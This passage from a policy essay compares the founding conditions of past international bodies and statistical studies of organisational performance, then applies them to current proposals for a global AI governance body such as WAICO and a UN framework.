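Codex also began with voluntary contributions and a deficit, so money alone doesn't explain GPAI's failure. But Codex was already writing standards that exporters wanted, and FAO and WHO later funded it from their regular budgets. GPAI had no comparable product when its funding became a problem.

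### The eight bodies side by side

The entries for the four agencies describe the telegraph union of 1865, the WMO Convention of 1947, the Chicago Convention of 1944 and Codex in 1961–63.

| Founding condition | ITU | WMO | ICAO | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from joining | Strong: telegrams abroad needed foreign lines | Strong: forecasts needed foreign data | Strong: airlines needed foreign airspace | Moderate: importers could ignore the standards |
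| Leading powers inside | Mostly: Britain came later | Mostly: Germany was shut out | Mostly: the Soviet Union stayed away | Yes: the United States and western Europe |
| Narrow mandate | Yes: states kept control over content | Yes: weather data and methods | Yes: wider plans failed | Yes, though health and trade could conflict |
| Earlier practice | Very strong: regional treaties | Very strong: 74 years of joint work | Very strong: ICAN's annexes | Very strong: dairy and European standards |
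| Agreed measures | Yes: word counts, the franc and Morse | Largely: common codes and cloud types | Largely: draft technical rules | Partly: few common laboratory methods |
| Industry backing | Barely tested: states ran most networks | Untested: states ran the services | Strong for technical rules: they cut airlines' costs | Strong: firms helped write drafts |
| Outside enforcement | Little: networks hardly needed it | Little: mainly aviation rules | Strong: states could refuse aircraft | None: trade rules came in 1995 |

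| Founding condition | IMCO, 1948 | ITO, 1948 | Atomic authority, 1946 | GPAI, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from joining | Moderate: useful safety rules, unwelcome economic ones | Disputed: each state wanted exceptions | Strong if all complied, but a secret bomb was worth more | Weak: outsiders missed little |
| Leading powers inside | Partly: the Scandinavian shipping states held back | No: the United States never ratified | No: the Soviet Union refused | Partly: the United States but not China |
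| Narrow mandate | No, until reservations removed the economic tasks | No: it covered most trade policy | No: it would run a whole industry | Narrow in practice, but members disputed it |
| Earlier practice | Some: safety treaties but no permanent body | Some: tariff deals between pairs of countries | None: the technology was new and secret | Little: OECD principles from 2019 |
| Agreed measures | Largely: tonnage and safety rules | Partly: tariffs were clear, fair treatment of investors was not | Partly: experts could track uranium, but governments disputed inspection | Few: the OECD wrote the definitions |
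| Industry backing | No: shipowners feared government control | No: American manufacturers opposed it | Untested: governments controlled the technology | Barely tested: it set no rules for firms |
| Outside enforcement | None: IMCO could only advise | On paper: the International Court | None: the great powers kept their veto | None: there was nothing to enforce |

The two groups differ most clearly in their mandates, which were narrow for all four agencies and for none of the three bodies from the 1940s. The histories of the failures are stronger evidence than this count, because they show narrower arrangements surviving where broader ones failed. Members removed IMCO's economic tasks before it first met, GATT outlived the ITO, and states settled for a nuclear agency with modest powers after the plan for an atomic authority failed. ICAO also emerged when broader plans at Chicago failed. However,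 GPAI had a fairly narrow task and still struggled, so a narrow mandate also has to be clear and produce something that members want.

A narrow mandate helps a body start, but that doesn't mean the body will solve the original problem. The Baruch Plan was meant to keep atomic bombs out of national hands. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, could operate because it left existing bombs alone. An AI body with a narrow mandate might be just as easy to found because it also left the original problem alone.

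The groups also differ, though only by degree, in how much earlier practice they could build on. The four agencies all took over many existing rules or routines. IMCO had some, the ITO and GPAI had fewer, and the atomic authority would have had none.

Industry backing fits the pattern in cases where private firms ran the activity. Firms supported technical rules for aviation and food, but opposed IMCO and the ITO, largely because those mandates reached into their business. The table therefore cannot separate the effect of industry backing from that of a narrow mandate. Marconi's defeat in 1906 is also a counterexample.

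Whether an agency can succeed without a leading power seems to depend on the problem. The telegraph union managed without Britain, and ICAO managed without the Soviet Union, whose aircraft had to follow local rules when they flew abroad. Other countries' rules could not restrain a Soviet bomb programme inside the Soviet Union. Trade falls between aviation and nuclear weapons, but the ITO offered its other members little without access to the American market.

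Agreed measures and outside enforcement don't distinguish the bodies that failed or stalled from the others. IMCO stalled even though its subject was well measured, while Codex started with few common laboratory methods and no enforcement. Both conditions may still affect later results. The gain from joining distinguishes the two groups only weakly, because atomic control failed despite offering perhaps the largest shared gain.

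### How much eight cases can support

Chance could easily produce such a pattern. Suppose a condition has no effect and five of the eight bodies happen to have it. Four of the 56 ways to choose those five include all four founded agencies, so the chance of this is about 7%. The narrow mandate fits this case if GPAI's mandate counts as narrow. But with seven unrelated conditions of this kind, the chance that at least one separates the groups equally well is about 40%.

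In practice the conditions are related, and most are matters of degree. Another reader could call IMCO's earlier practice strong, given the safety treaties. It is also hard to judge a founding without being influenced by what became of the body. The comparison can therefore cast doubt on whether a condition is necessary more easily than it can prove that a condition matters. For example, Codex alone shows that a body can start without outside enforcement.

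### Was it the post-war moment?

The main rival explanation is that the end of the war made governments unusually willing to create international bodies. If so, the conditions may have mattered little. *From GATT to WTO*, an economic history of the trade system, argues that the Havana Charter came too late to benefit from this willingness.

| Text | Date of the proposal or agreement | In force |
|---|---|---|
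| Chicago Convention (ICAO) | December 1944 | April 1947 |
| American plan for atomic energy | June 1946 | Never |
| WMO Convention | October 1947 | March 1950 |
| IMCO Convention | March 1948 | March 1958 |
| Havana Charter (ITO) | March 1948 | Never |
| Ship safety convention | 1948 | November 1952 |

The agreements of 1948 did worse than the earlier ones, which gives this explanation some support. But timing can't explain why the three texts of 1948 fared so differently. The clearest evidence comes from the United States. Truman sent the Havana Charter, a broad trade agreement, to Congress in April 1949, but it made no progress there. That December the United States ratified the technical rules of the ship safety convention, and a year later it gave up on the charter.

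Atomic energy is a harder case for the rival explanation, because the plan came less than a year after Hiroshima, when the sense of crisis was strongest. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works and finds support for the idea that a transformative technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible, even if most of them fail. In one of those works, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. On that account, the two governments needed a shared interest in restraint more than a burst of goodwill.

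A post-war moment was not always necessary either. Governments founded the telegraph union in 1865 and Codex in the early 1960s, though Codex depended on two parent organisations from the 1940s. The end of the Second World War probably helped most where officials already had a text to work from. The weather directors had a draft treaty from 1939, and the delegates at Chicago had ICAN's annexes. The planners of atomic control had to invent almost everything in a few months.

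## Statistical studies of what makes international bodies work

Eight founding histories are too few to separate the effects of different conditions. Two research projects cover many more cases. One compares the performance of more than 50 organisations, and the other pools 224 evaluations of treaties. Both start from bodies or treaties that already exist, so they can't explain why some plans, like the trade charter of 1948, never took effect.

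*Beyond Institutional Design* (Lall, 2017) opens by comparing FAO with the World Food Programme (WFP), which delivers food aid. Nearly every state takes part in each, both have about 4,000 full-time staff, and both are supposed to improve the world's food security. Yet in British and Australian ratings of 50 organisations, WFP ranked eighth and FAO fifth from the bottom.

Lall blames member states for poor performance, whereas some earlier critics blamed international officials who chase bigger budgets or pursue their own projects. Before a body exists, governments want it to serve a shared goal, but afterwards each has reasons to use it for national ends, and nobody can force a powerful state to respect the body's rules. On this theory, bodies do better when their staff have policy autonomy, meaning the freedom to propose, budget and decide without control by single member states.

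### How the scores work

Between 2008 and 2013 the British, Australian, Swedish, Dutch and Danish governments rated organisations they helped fund. The British and Australian reviews each covered 41 organisations and graded them on delivery of results, contribution to international goals, attention to costs, financial management, transparency and strategic management. The Danish review covered 17 and gave each a single overall grade. Lall combined each government's grades into an index, put the five indices on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them.

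The governments tended to agree with one another. The average correlation between one government's ratings and the others' was 0.49, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. But the reviews were not independent. *Making International Institutions Work* (Lall 2023), a book that extends the study, lists the British review among the sources for the Danish and Dutch ones.

To measure autonomy in practice, Lall surveyed the heads of all 53 organisations. An organisation gets one point if its permanent staff propose policies, one if they draft the budget and one if they prepare the governing body's agenda. It gets another point if the governing body usually decides by simple majority, half a point if it needs a larger majority and nothing if it needs unanimity. It also gets up to a point each for the share of contributions from donors other than states and the share of income it earns itself,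 both taken from financial statements, for a maximum of six points. Lall scored autonomy on paper on the same six items, using the organisation's treaty or rules.

The two food agencies show what the items mean.

| Item | FAO's rules | FAO in practice | WFP in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing policies | The director-general | Committees of state delegates | Staff |
| Drafting the budget | The director-general | Committees of state delegates | Staff |
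| Setting the agenda | The director-general | Mostly the same committees | Almost entirely staff |
| Deciding | Simple majority, or two-thirds on some matters | Almost always consensus | Usually consensus, but often a vote on sensitive matters |
| Contributions from non-state donors | No explicit permission | 12% | 15% |
| Income it earns itself | Allowed | 3% | 5% |

The finances of FAO and WFP barely differ, so the contrast lies mainly in who writes the proposals. Their tasks also differ, which makes the comparison less fair than it looks. WFP can count the people it feeds. Lall faults FAO because the number of undernourished people worldwide has hardly changed in 40 years, but that number depends on far more than FAO's work.

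### Practice predicts ratings and paper does not

Lall then found that, among organisations of similar size, age and presence in the field, each extra point of autonomy in practice went with a rating 0.111 higher on the scale from 0 to 1. The estimate is significant at the 1% level, so chance would rarely produce one this large if autonomy had no link with ratings. The link also appeared in each government's ratings separately, except Denmark's, which covered few organisations.

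The estimate for autonomy on paper was 0.018 (standard error 0.022), which is not statistically significant. The data fit anything from a slight harm (−0.025 per point) to a gain of 0.061, so formal rules may still help. But even the top of that range is about half the estimate for autonomy in practice, so it seems unlikely that a good charter matters as much as good practice.

Formal rules were also a poor guide to practice. The two scores had a correlation of 0.35, so differences in the rules account for about 12% of the differences in practice. In the 2023 book, which covers 54 organisations and ratings up to 2018, there is practically no correlation (−0.05). Almost half the organisations had at least one governing body that was supposed to vote but worked by consensus. On agendas and budgets, by contrast, staff often did more than the rules required.

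The main result held in this larger sample. Lall estimates that an increase of one standard deviation in autonomy in practice moves an organisation from the middle of the ratings to the 74th percentile, while the same increase in autonomy on paper moves it to the 52nd.

### What gives staff room to act

Staff independence may come from something other than the charter. Lall found that organisations had more autonomy in practice when they had strong working alliances beyond their member governments, for example with charities, companies or other international bodies. Lall's score for these alliances is higher when partnerships involve real joint work, when partners operate in the same field and region, and when they spend more than ten times as much as the organisation.

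Partner organisations can lobby their home governments and replace money that a government withholds. WFP works with about 1,250 non-governmental organisations, and one of its officials credited charities such as CARE with helping to end American opposition to buying food near the people who need it. But 58% of FAO's partnerships were purely symbolic.

This finding needs care when applied to a body that writes standards, because such a body's richest partners will often be the firms whose products it sets limits for, as at Codex. Money from companies raises an organisation's autonomy score just as money from charities does, so a secretariat could score well by depending on industry instead of governments.

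Organisations that did technically complex work also tended to have more autonomy. Lall measured complexity by whether staff do their own research and by how many senior managers have a graduate qualification in the organisation's field. Organisations whose staff do their own research scored about 0.7 points higher on autonomy. The explanation is that governments find it hard to write rival proposals on a subject they don't understand, or to see in advance who would win or lose from a policy. In 2011 only one of FAO's senior managers had a graduate qualification in agricultural science or public health, whereas more than half of WFP's had one in engineering or business administration, the relevant fields for an organisation that runs ships, aircraft and trucks.

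### Does success buy freedom?

Governments may leave successful organisations alone. The survey's timing adds to this concern, because the heads answered after the ratings had appeared, and those whose organisations were rated well may be inclined to say that the staff are in charge.

Lall tried to address reverse causation with two regressions. The first predicts each organisation's autonomy from the technical complexity of its work, and the second relates performance ratings to this predicted autonomy. A good rating can't make the work more technical, at least in the short run, so it should not affect the prediction. Autonomy still predicted performance. However, the method assumes that complexity improves ratings only through autonomy, which is doubtful because managers trained in their field probably do better work whoever controls the agenda. Lall concedes that nobody can verify the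 assumption and treats the result with caution.

Lall's book estimates the effects of autonomy and performance on each other and finds that each raises the other. Lall concludes that autonomy has the larger and more consistent effect. The evidence that its effect is more consistent is good, because autonomy significantly raised six of seven measures of performance, while performance significantly raised autonomy in only eight of 21 tests. The claim that its effect is larger is more doubtful. A typical step up in autonomy moves an organisation to the 86th percentile of average performance ratings, but a typical step up in ratings moves it to the 95th percentile of autonomy. A body may therefore have to earn a good part of its independence by doing useful work first.

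### None of the four agencies is in the sample

The 2023 book's full list of 54 organisations leaves out ICAO, ITU, WMO and Codex, as well as the shipping organisation IMO and the IAEA, the most popular model for an AI body. It includes FAO and WHO, the parent organisations of Codex. Donors rated the organisations they funded, so the list has 19 organisations working on economic development, 12 on public health and nine on humanitarian aid, but only a few, such as the WTO, that deal mainly with rules.

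This matters because the kind of work a body does affects the scores. In place of technical complexity, the book uses a related factor, how hard it is for governments to monitor a task.

| Task | Difference in autonomy score |
|---|---|
| Designing programmes | +1.23 |
| Running operations in the field | +1.12 |
| Allocating money or supplies | +0.51 |
| Building states' capacity | −0.18 (not significant) |
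| Monitoring whether states comply | −0.37 (not significant) |
| Helping states reach agreements | −1.09 |

Organisations score 2.9 points on average. Of these tasks, helping states reach agreements is the closest to what the four agencies do, and it is associated with a score about one point lower. Lall's explanation is that governments are present when their delegates negotiate but cannot monitor every delivery.

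Organisations that help states reach agreements also received lower ratings from all six sources the book uses. They may perform worse, but the reviews came from aid agencies under pressure to show results for their money, and vaccinated children are easier to present as results than a telephone standard. The World Bank and the vaccine alliance Gavi ranked near the top, while the UN's trade and development conference was among the five lowest.

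Codex would probably score low on autonomy, because governments host and pay for most of its committees and the Commission seeks consensus. Yet it has produced more than 200 food standards and thousands of pesticide limits. Lall treats FAO's retreat into compiling data, giving advice and writing voluntary codes as a symptom of its weakness, but governments founded Codex to write such codes. The study, though good evidence about bodies that spend money, is therefore weaker evidence about those that write rules.

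### Which treaties worked

The other project asked whether treaties achieve their aims. Its leader describes the ten years of work in an article for Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy. The team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects statistically. It then combined the results of the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis.

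Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, summarise the findings for policymakers. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effect overall, though in some of these fields this may be because there are too few rigorous studies. Studies also linked the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade to benefits outside its purpose, namely less child labour and easier migration to new member countries.

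The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child did worst, and studies linked it to more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them. The finding may also be partly due to nearly every state having ratified the convention, which leaves few others for comparison.

The team also compared four features that negotiators can write into a treaty: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement (penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion). Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results.

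The pooled results can show that enforcement tends to help, but not by how much. The studies measured things as different as child labour and trade, so the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Suppose one study finds that a treaty cut pollution by 20%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, and another finds a cut of 2%, with a standard error of 1 percentage point. Both have a Z of 2, although the first effect is ten times as large.

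The result could also be due to chance. If none of the four features had any effect, there would still be about a 19% chance that at least one would pass a 5% test. This is less worrying because the team's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed enforcement as a planned comparison. But the protocol defined enforcement more broadly, including "naming and shaming" as well as fines and legal penalties.

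A bigger problem is that states choose which treaties get penalties. If they accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply, treaties with enforcement will look more effective even if nobody uses the penalties. Fearon's argument that states avoid negotiating deals they can't enforce supports this concern.

Treaties seemed to have less effect when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because each country's objections weaken the text. Much the same happened to the trade charter. Treaties from economic bodies such as the OECD and the WTO also had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not. That comparison is less useful to governments founding a body, since the economic bodies mostly negotiate on trade and finance, where treaties work well anyway.

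The studies also found larger effects when measuring from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiating may itself change how governments behave. It is just as possible that governments sign when they are about to change their policies anyway.

### Setting the statistics beside the histories

Neither project tested the seven founding conditions directly, but some of the measures come close.

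| Founding condition | Closest measure in the statistics | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from joining | Treaties compared by field | Only trade and finance worked consistently |
| Leading powers inside | Whether one economy dominates the membership | No clear link with ratings |
| Narrow mandate | Number of policy fields covered | No clear link with ratings |
| Earlier practice | None | Untested |
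| Agreed measures | None | Untested |
| Industry backing | Alliances beyond governments, including companies | More autonomy in practice |
| Outside enforcement | Penalties in the treaty | Better results outside trade and finance |

The treaty review and the agencies' histories agree most clearly that enforcement matters. Some governments hired air safety inspectors once their airlines stood to lose American routes, and Codex texts gained influence once the WTO could use them in trade disputes. The review found no benefit from transparency or oversight alone, which fits the weak compliance with ICAO's Standards before outside checks began. However, it measured penalties in the treaties themselves, while the effective pressure in aviation and food came mostly from large markets and the WTO.

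The histories also support the link between technical work and freedom from interference, but only partly. The experts who draft the rules at ICAO and ITU mostly come from governments and companies, so governments know what they are doing. The experts have room to work because governments have little reason to interfere with most of what they write. A technical subject gives little protection from interference when governments can see who would gain and lose. The science behind the Codex limits for ractopamine was complicated, but every meat exporter and importer knew which side it was on, and the vote was almost a tie.

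The findings conflict most sharply on founding design. In the comparison of eight bodies, a narrow mandate most clearly separated those that started well from those that failed or stalled. Lall, however, found no clear link between the number of policy fields an organisation covers and its ratings, and almost no link between its formal rules and its performance.

Part of the conflict is only apparent. The trade organisation and the atomic authority never existed, so no donor could rate them, and a study of working organisations can't detect a condition that decides whether a body starts at all. The measure of breadth is also crude. The organisations cover 1.4 fields on average and none covers more than three, so breadth varies too little to explain much. IMCO would count as narrow because it dealt only with shipping, yet its power to examine shipowners' business practices helped delay it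 for ten years.

Powers written into a charter may not be used in practice. Two powers in the Chicago Convention, which established ICAO, were to refuse substandard aircraft and to rule on disputes between states, and both went largely unused for decades.

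## Who would found a global AI body, and with what mandate

In July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked governments to agree on a framework for AI risks within a year, and a week later Britain announced its own plan for the G20. Governments are already trying to found AI bodies, so the first four founding conditions can be applied to real cases.

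### What a state would gain by joining

The gain depends on which rules the body would make. Some proposed AI rules are coordination problems, and others are cooperation problems.

| Proposed rule | Kind of problem | What a state loses by staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Shared methods for testing models | Coordination, with a quarrel over whose method | Its say over the method, and perhaps acceptance of its tests abroad |
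| A common format for incident reports | Coordination | Easy comparison with incidents elsewhere |
| A duty to report incidents | Cooperation | Warnings from other countries, if they cut it off |
| Common rules for how AI agents exchange messages | Coordination | Contact with agents that follow the rules |
| Limits on dangerous capabilities | Cooperation | Little, as long as the others keep the limits |
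| Slower development | Cooperation | Little, and it may take the lead |
| Shared computing power and training | Neither: some states pay and others receive | The benefits, if members keep them to themselves |

Shared test methods are the closest thing in AI to a telegraph code. If ten countries each want to test five new models by their own methods, the firms face 50 tests, but they face only five if all ten countries accept one method. Governments may argue over which method to use, because a test can favour one country's models, but once they agree, none gains by abandoning it. However, a state can use the common method without joining the body that wrote it, as American regulators did with ICAN's rules in the 1930s.

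Agreeing on a format for incident reports is much easier than getting states to fill it in. A government that reports a serious failure faces embarrassment and lost sales, while most of the benefit goes to other countries that run similar systems. Suppose ten states each find five incidents a year, and each report does 3 units of harm to the state that files it and brings 1 unit of benefit to every other state. A state that reports everything loses 15 units and gains 45 from the others' reports. If it reports nothing, it avoids the loss of 15 but forgoes the 45 if the others find out and cut it off. The compliance condition, C < p × L, becomes 15 < p × 45, so the state will report only if p, the chance of being caught, is above one in three.

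Weather services met this condition easily because a missing report left a gap on the map the same day, whereas an unreported AI incident leaves no such gap. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, interviewed in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), thinks international action might be achievable on detecting incidents and sharing information about them. That seems right, but the body would need its own way of hearing about incidents, for example from users or security researchers.

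Limits on dangerous capabilities are much harder. In the racing example, a state does better by racing whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0). But those payoffs leave out the danger of the technology itself. Suppose that if anyone races, there is a chance q of a disaster that leaves both states with −10. Racing alone is then worth

4 × (1 − q) − 10 × q = 4 − 14q

which is less than 3 once q is above 1/14, or about 7%. A government that puts the risk at 10% expects 2.6 from racing alone, so it prefers to hold back if the other side does. A government that puts the risk at 5% expects 3.3 and races.

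Fear alone doesn't produce restraint, though. If the other state races anyway, and a second racer adds no extra danger, a government that believes in a 10% risk expects −1 from holding back and −0.1 from racing, so it races. Each government therefore has to believe that the risk is high and that the other government believes it too. This is the best argument for a shared scientific assessment, and it is far from clear that the two leading governments hold these beliefs yet. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a July discussion among policy specialists. Some thought China's policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only after evidence of human-level AI, while others thought recent American releases had already begun to change their minds.

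Most governments want an AI body to help them build capacity. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. By joining, a country without a frontier developer would gain access to models, computing power and training, which is closer to foreign aid than to anything the ITU does.

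WAICO offers this kind of gain. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) says China plans about 5,000 training places through regional cooperation centres. But anyone can download the leading Chinese open-weight models without joining, which makes membership less valuable. Chatham House also cites a press report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should keep that access. Restricting it would make Chinese models less popular abroad, but could make WAICO more attractive if Beijing exempted members.

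The United States can use access in the same way. It leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. After the American government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, according to Tanner and colleagues.

States that want access have a lot to gain from joining. The gain is moderate for test methods and report formats, because outsiders can copy them. For limits on dangerous capabilities, states would gain too little to join unless the leading governments came to share a fairly high estimate of the danger.

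### Which leading powers are inside

The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The other 191 UN members can agree on test methods without those two, but they cannot slow frontier AI by limiting only their own development. In 1944 the United States also dominated aviation, with most of the world's transport aircraft, but it needed British landing places. Other countries can now bargain with access to their markets and their parts of the chip supply chain, but they may not be willing to.

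**WAICO** includes one of the two powers, China. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It sits outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global (2026). Members sit on a Council, and a Secretariat in Shanghai carries out its decisions. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work, lists the first 37 signatories, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Pakistan, Iran and Vietnam. The list has no G7 countries or EU members, and it also lacks India and South Korea.

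China's Foreign Ministry said on 9 November that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify (曹 and 孙, 2026). WAICO needs only three ratifications to start, which worries the international lawyer Magliveras (2026). Its Council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. With three members, two could make a decision. With all 38, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 votes, fewer than half the membership, would then be enough.

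A low threshold makes a body easy to start. ICAO needed 26 ratifications and WMO needed 30. The shipping convention also required ratification by seven states with large fleets. This slowed it down but guaranteed that the organisation would include some of the states that mattered most, which WAICO's threshold does not do.

Western reactions have been cool. Participants in a discussion described by Tanner and colleagues called WAICO more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments, with no Western and few African members. They were wrong about African membership, since *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) counts ten African countries among the 29 founders. Veronika Blablová, in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, sees WAICO mostly as a container for China's existing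 projects with individual countries. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 takes it more seriously, because a body that trains officials and convenes governments can gradually change what counts as normal practice, whatever its treaty says.

The Paris air commission, ICAN, is an uncomfortable precedent for WAICO because the United States insisted on replacing it in 1944. An American government that eventually wanted a global AI body might well insist on replacing one headquartered in Shanghai. ICAN's successor inherited its rules, so WAICO's technical work would not necessarily be wasted even then.

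**The UN** includes nearly every country, but with little commitment. The General Assembly created the 40-member scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first Dialogue, according to Stokel-Walker, but the United States took part only at working level. The panel has a three-year remit, and the Dialogue so far has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

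Guterres called for a framework on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports the one-year deadline. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to create the panel and the Dialogue, told Stokel-Walker that persuading the American government to back the UN would be "an extremely uphill task".

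Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said it would use the year to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The G20 has no treaty or permanent secretariat, so a compact would not be binding, but the G20 does include the right governments to found a global AI body.

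| Body or initiative | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Outside | Founder and host | Outside |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Takes part at a low level | Takes part | Takes part |
| Pax Silica | Leads it | Outside | Joined in June 2026 |
| G7 work on AI | Member | Outside | Takes part |
| G20 (proposed Manchester Compact) | Member | Member | Member |

The United States is wary of international AI regulation and prefers a voluntary approach at home. An executive order of June 2026 sets up a framework in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to some frontier models before release, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Since the United States will not license its own developers, it is unlikely to let an international body do so.

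China presents itself as the partner of countries that American firms and export rules leave out. Xi Jinping says that AI must stay under human control and has called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems. Chatham House interprets "human control" as control by Communist Party bodies. The EU regulates AI by law but has delayed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months. At the Geneva Dialogue, the EU delegate asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

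A state can belong to both camps for now. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July.

Weighted votes could help persuade a reluctant power to join. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* notes that the International Seabed Authority, which deals with deep-sea mining, has no weighted votes and failed to get the United States to join. ITER, the fusion research project, has them and includes the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU. But the original weighted votes in the International Commission for Air Navigation (ICAN) kept neutral states away.

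The second condition holds only in the UN and the G20, which have no power over AI developers. No body that could write binding rules includes both leading powers. This is a nuisance for shared test methods, because two rival sets might develop side by side, as the Paris and Havana air conventions did. Limits on dangerous capabilities would probably fail without such a body.

### What the body would do

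*International AI Institutions* sorts proposals for new bodies into seven models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes four bodies that fit the same scheme. Snidal, whose work on coordination games appeared earlier, co-wrote the second paper.

| Model | Proposal by Ho and colleagues | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Commission on Frontier AI | Governments could come to share an estimate of the danger | Experts disagree, and evidence arrives late |
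| Political consensus and norms | None | Cheap, and open to everyone | Easy to sign and ignore |
| Coordination of policy | Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Closest to ICAO and Codex | Standards may avoid the most dangerous questions |
| Enforcement | The same organisation, if it monitors compliance | Changes the payoffs of racing | Needs both leading powers |
| Emergency response | None | All states want help in a crisis | Little to do until one comes |
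| Joint research | AI Safety Project | Rivals already share ITER | Firms guard their models |
| Sharing of benefits | Frontier AI Collaborative | What most governments ask for | May spread dangerous abilities as well |

The scientific model is the furthest along, because the UN panel already exists. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations in their first report because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The report acknowledges that, with this approach, the evidence may become clear too late to act on it. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that their commission would struggle to study risks that have not yet emerged, and that governments might politicise it.

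A variant avoids some of this by collecting facts instead of forecasts. *International AI Institutions* describes a plan by Mulgan and others for a Global AI Observatory, which would keep a standard incident database and a register of crucial AI systems, publish an annual report and help governments draft laws. The observatory resembles the modest Berne telegraph bureau, which members accepted after rejecting a stronger commission.

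ITER is an encouraging precedent for joint research, but AI safety differs from fusion in ways that weaken the comparison. Fusion has not yet given anyone a commercial or military lead, so ITER's members have little to hide from one another. A joint AI safety project would need access to the most capable models, which firms and governments have strong reasons to protect. It might also draw safety researchers away from the companies where they can do the most good.

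Sharing benefits is popular, and participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of AI chips. Also at the summit, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign lab's models in a crisis, and said this should be a condition of the sale (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). A small state could put that in a contract without an international body, if the lab wanted its business enough.

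Founders also have to choose between one body and several. Cihon and colleagues think a single body would carry more political weight, avoid duplicated work, and prevent governments from choosing whichever forum suits them. Poor countries would also find it easier to send delegates to one place than to ten. But a central body takes longer to set up, and a badly designed one might be worse than a fragmented system because everyone would be stuck with it. ITU's experience with the internet supports the concern about bad design a little, since engineers could fortunately develop TCP/IP elsewhere.

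International AI governance is currently fragmented. One participant in a discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate the existing organisations, like the conductor of an orchestra. *International AI Institutions* lists alternatives to founding a new body. Large markets can regulate AI at home and let the effects spread, lawyers can apply existing international law, and older agencies can take on AI work. ITU has begun to do this with a study group on AI benchmarks.

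None of the current initiatives has a mandate as narrow as those of the four agencies. Guterres's framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that need it. Testing and transparency are technical enough for the ICAO approach. Independent oversight of the most advanced models would affect the business of a few American and Chinese firms, much as the shipping body's powers over "unfair restrictive practices" affected shipowners. Governments that dislike the oversight could delay the whole framework, or sign it with reservations that remove that provision.

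WAICO instead fails the third condition, that a body should leave the division of markets to others. Its main functions include harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states. SESEC also lists capacity-building and a platform to match supply with demand. The work on standards and compatibility would suit a technical agency. But promoting open-source models and matching buyers with suppliers are bound to help Chinese firms, whose strategy is to make open-weight models the global default, as the economist Alicia García Herrero argues in the CEIAS collection.

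A global AI body could start with a narrow mandate covering test methods and a format for reporting incidents, and the founding record of earlier agencies suggests that governments would accept it. This mandate would leave out limits on dangerous capabilities, just as the mandate of the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, left out existing nuclear weapons. Careful wording cannot make those limits narrow in the same sense, because a limit on frontier AI is itself a decision about power.

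### How much practice there is to build on

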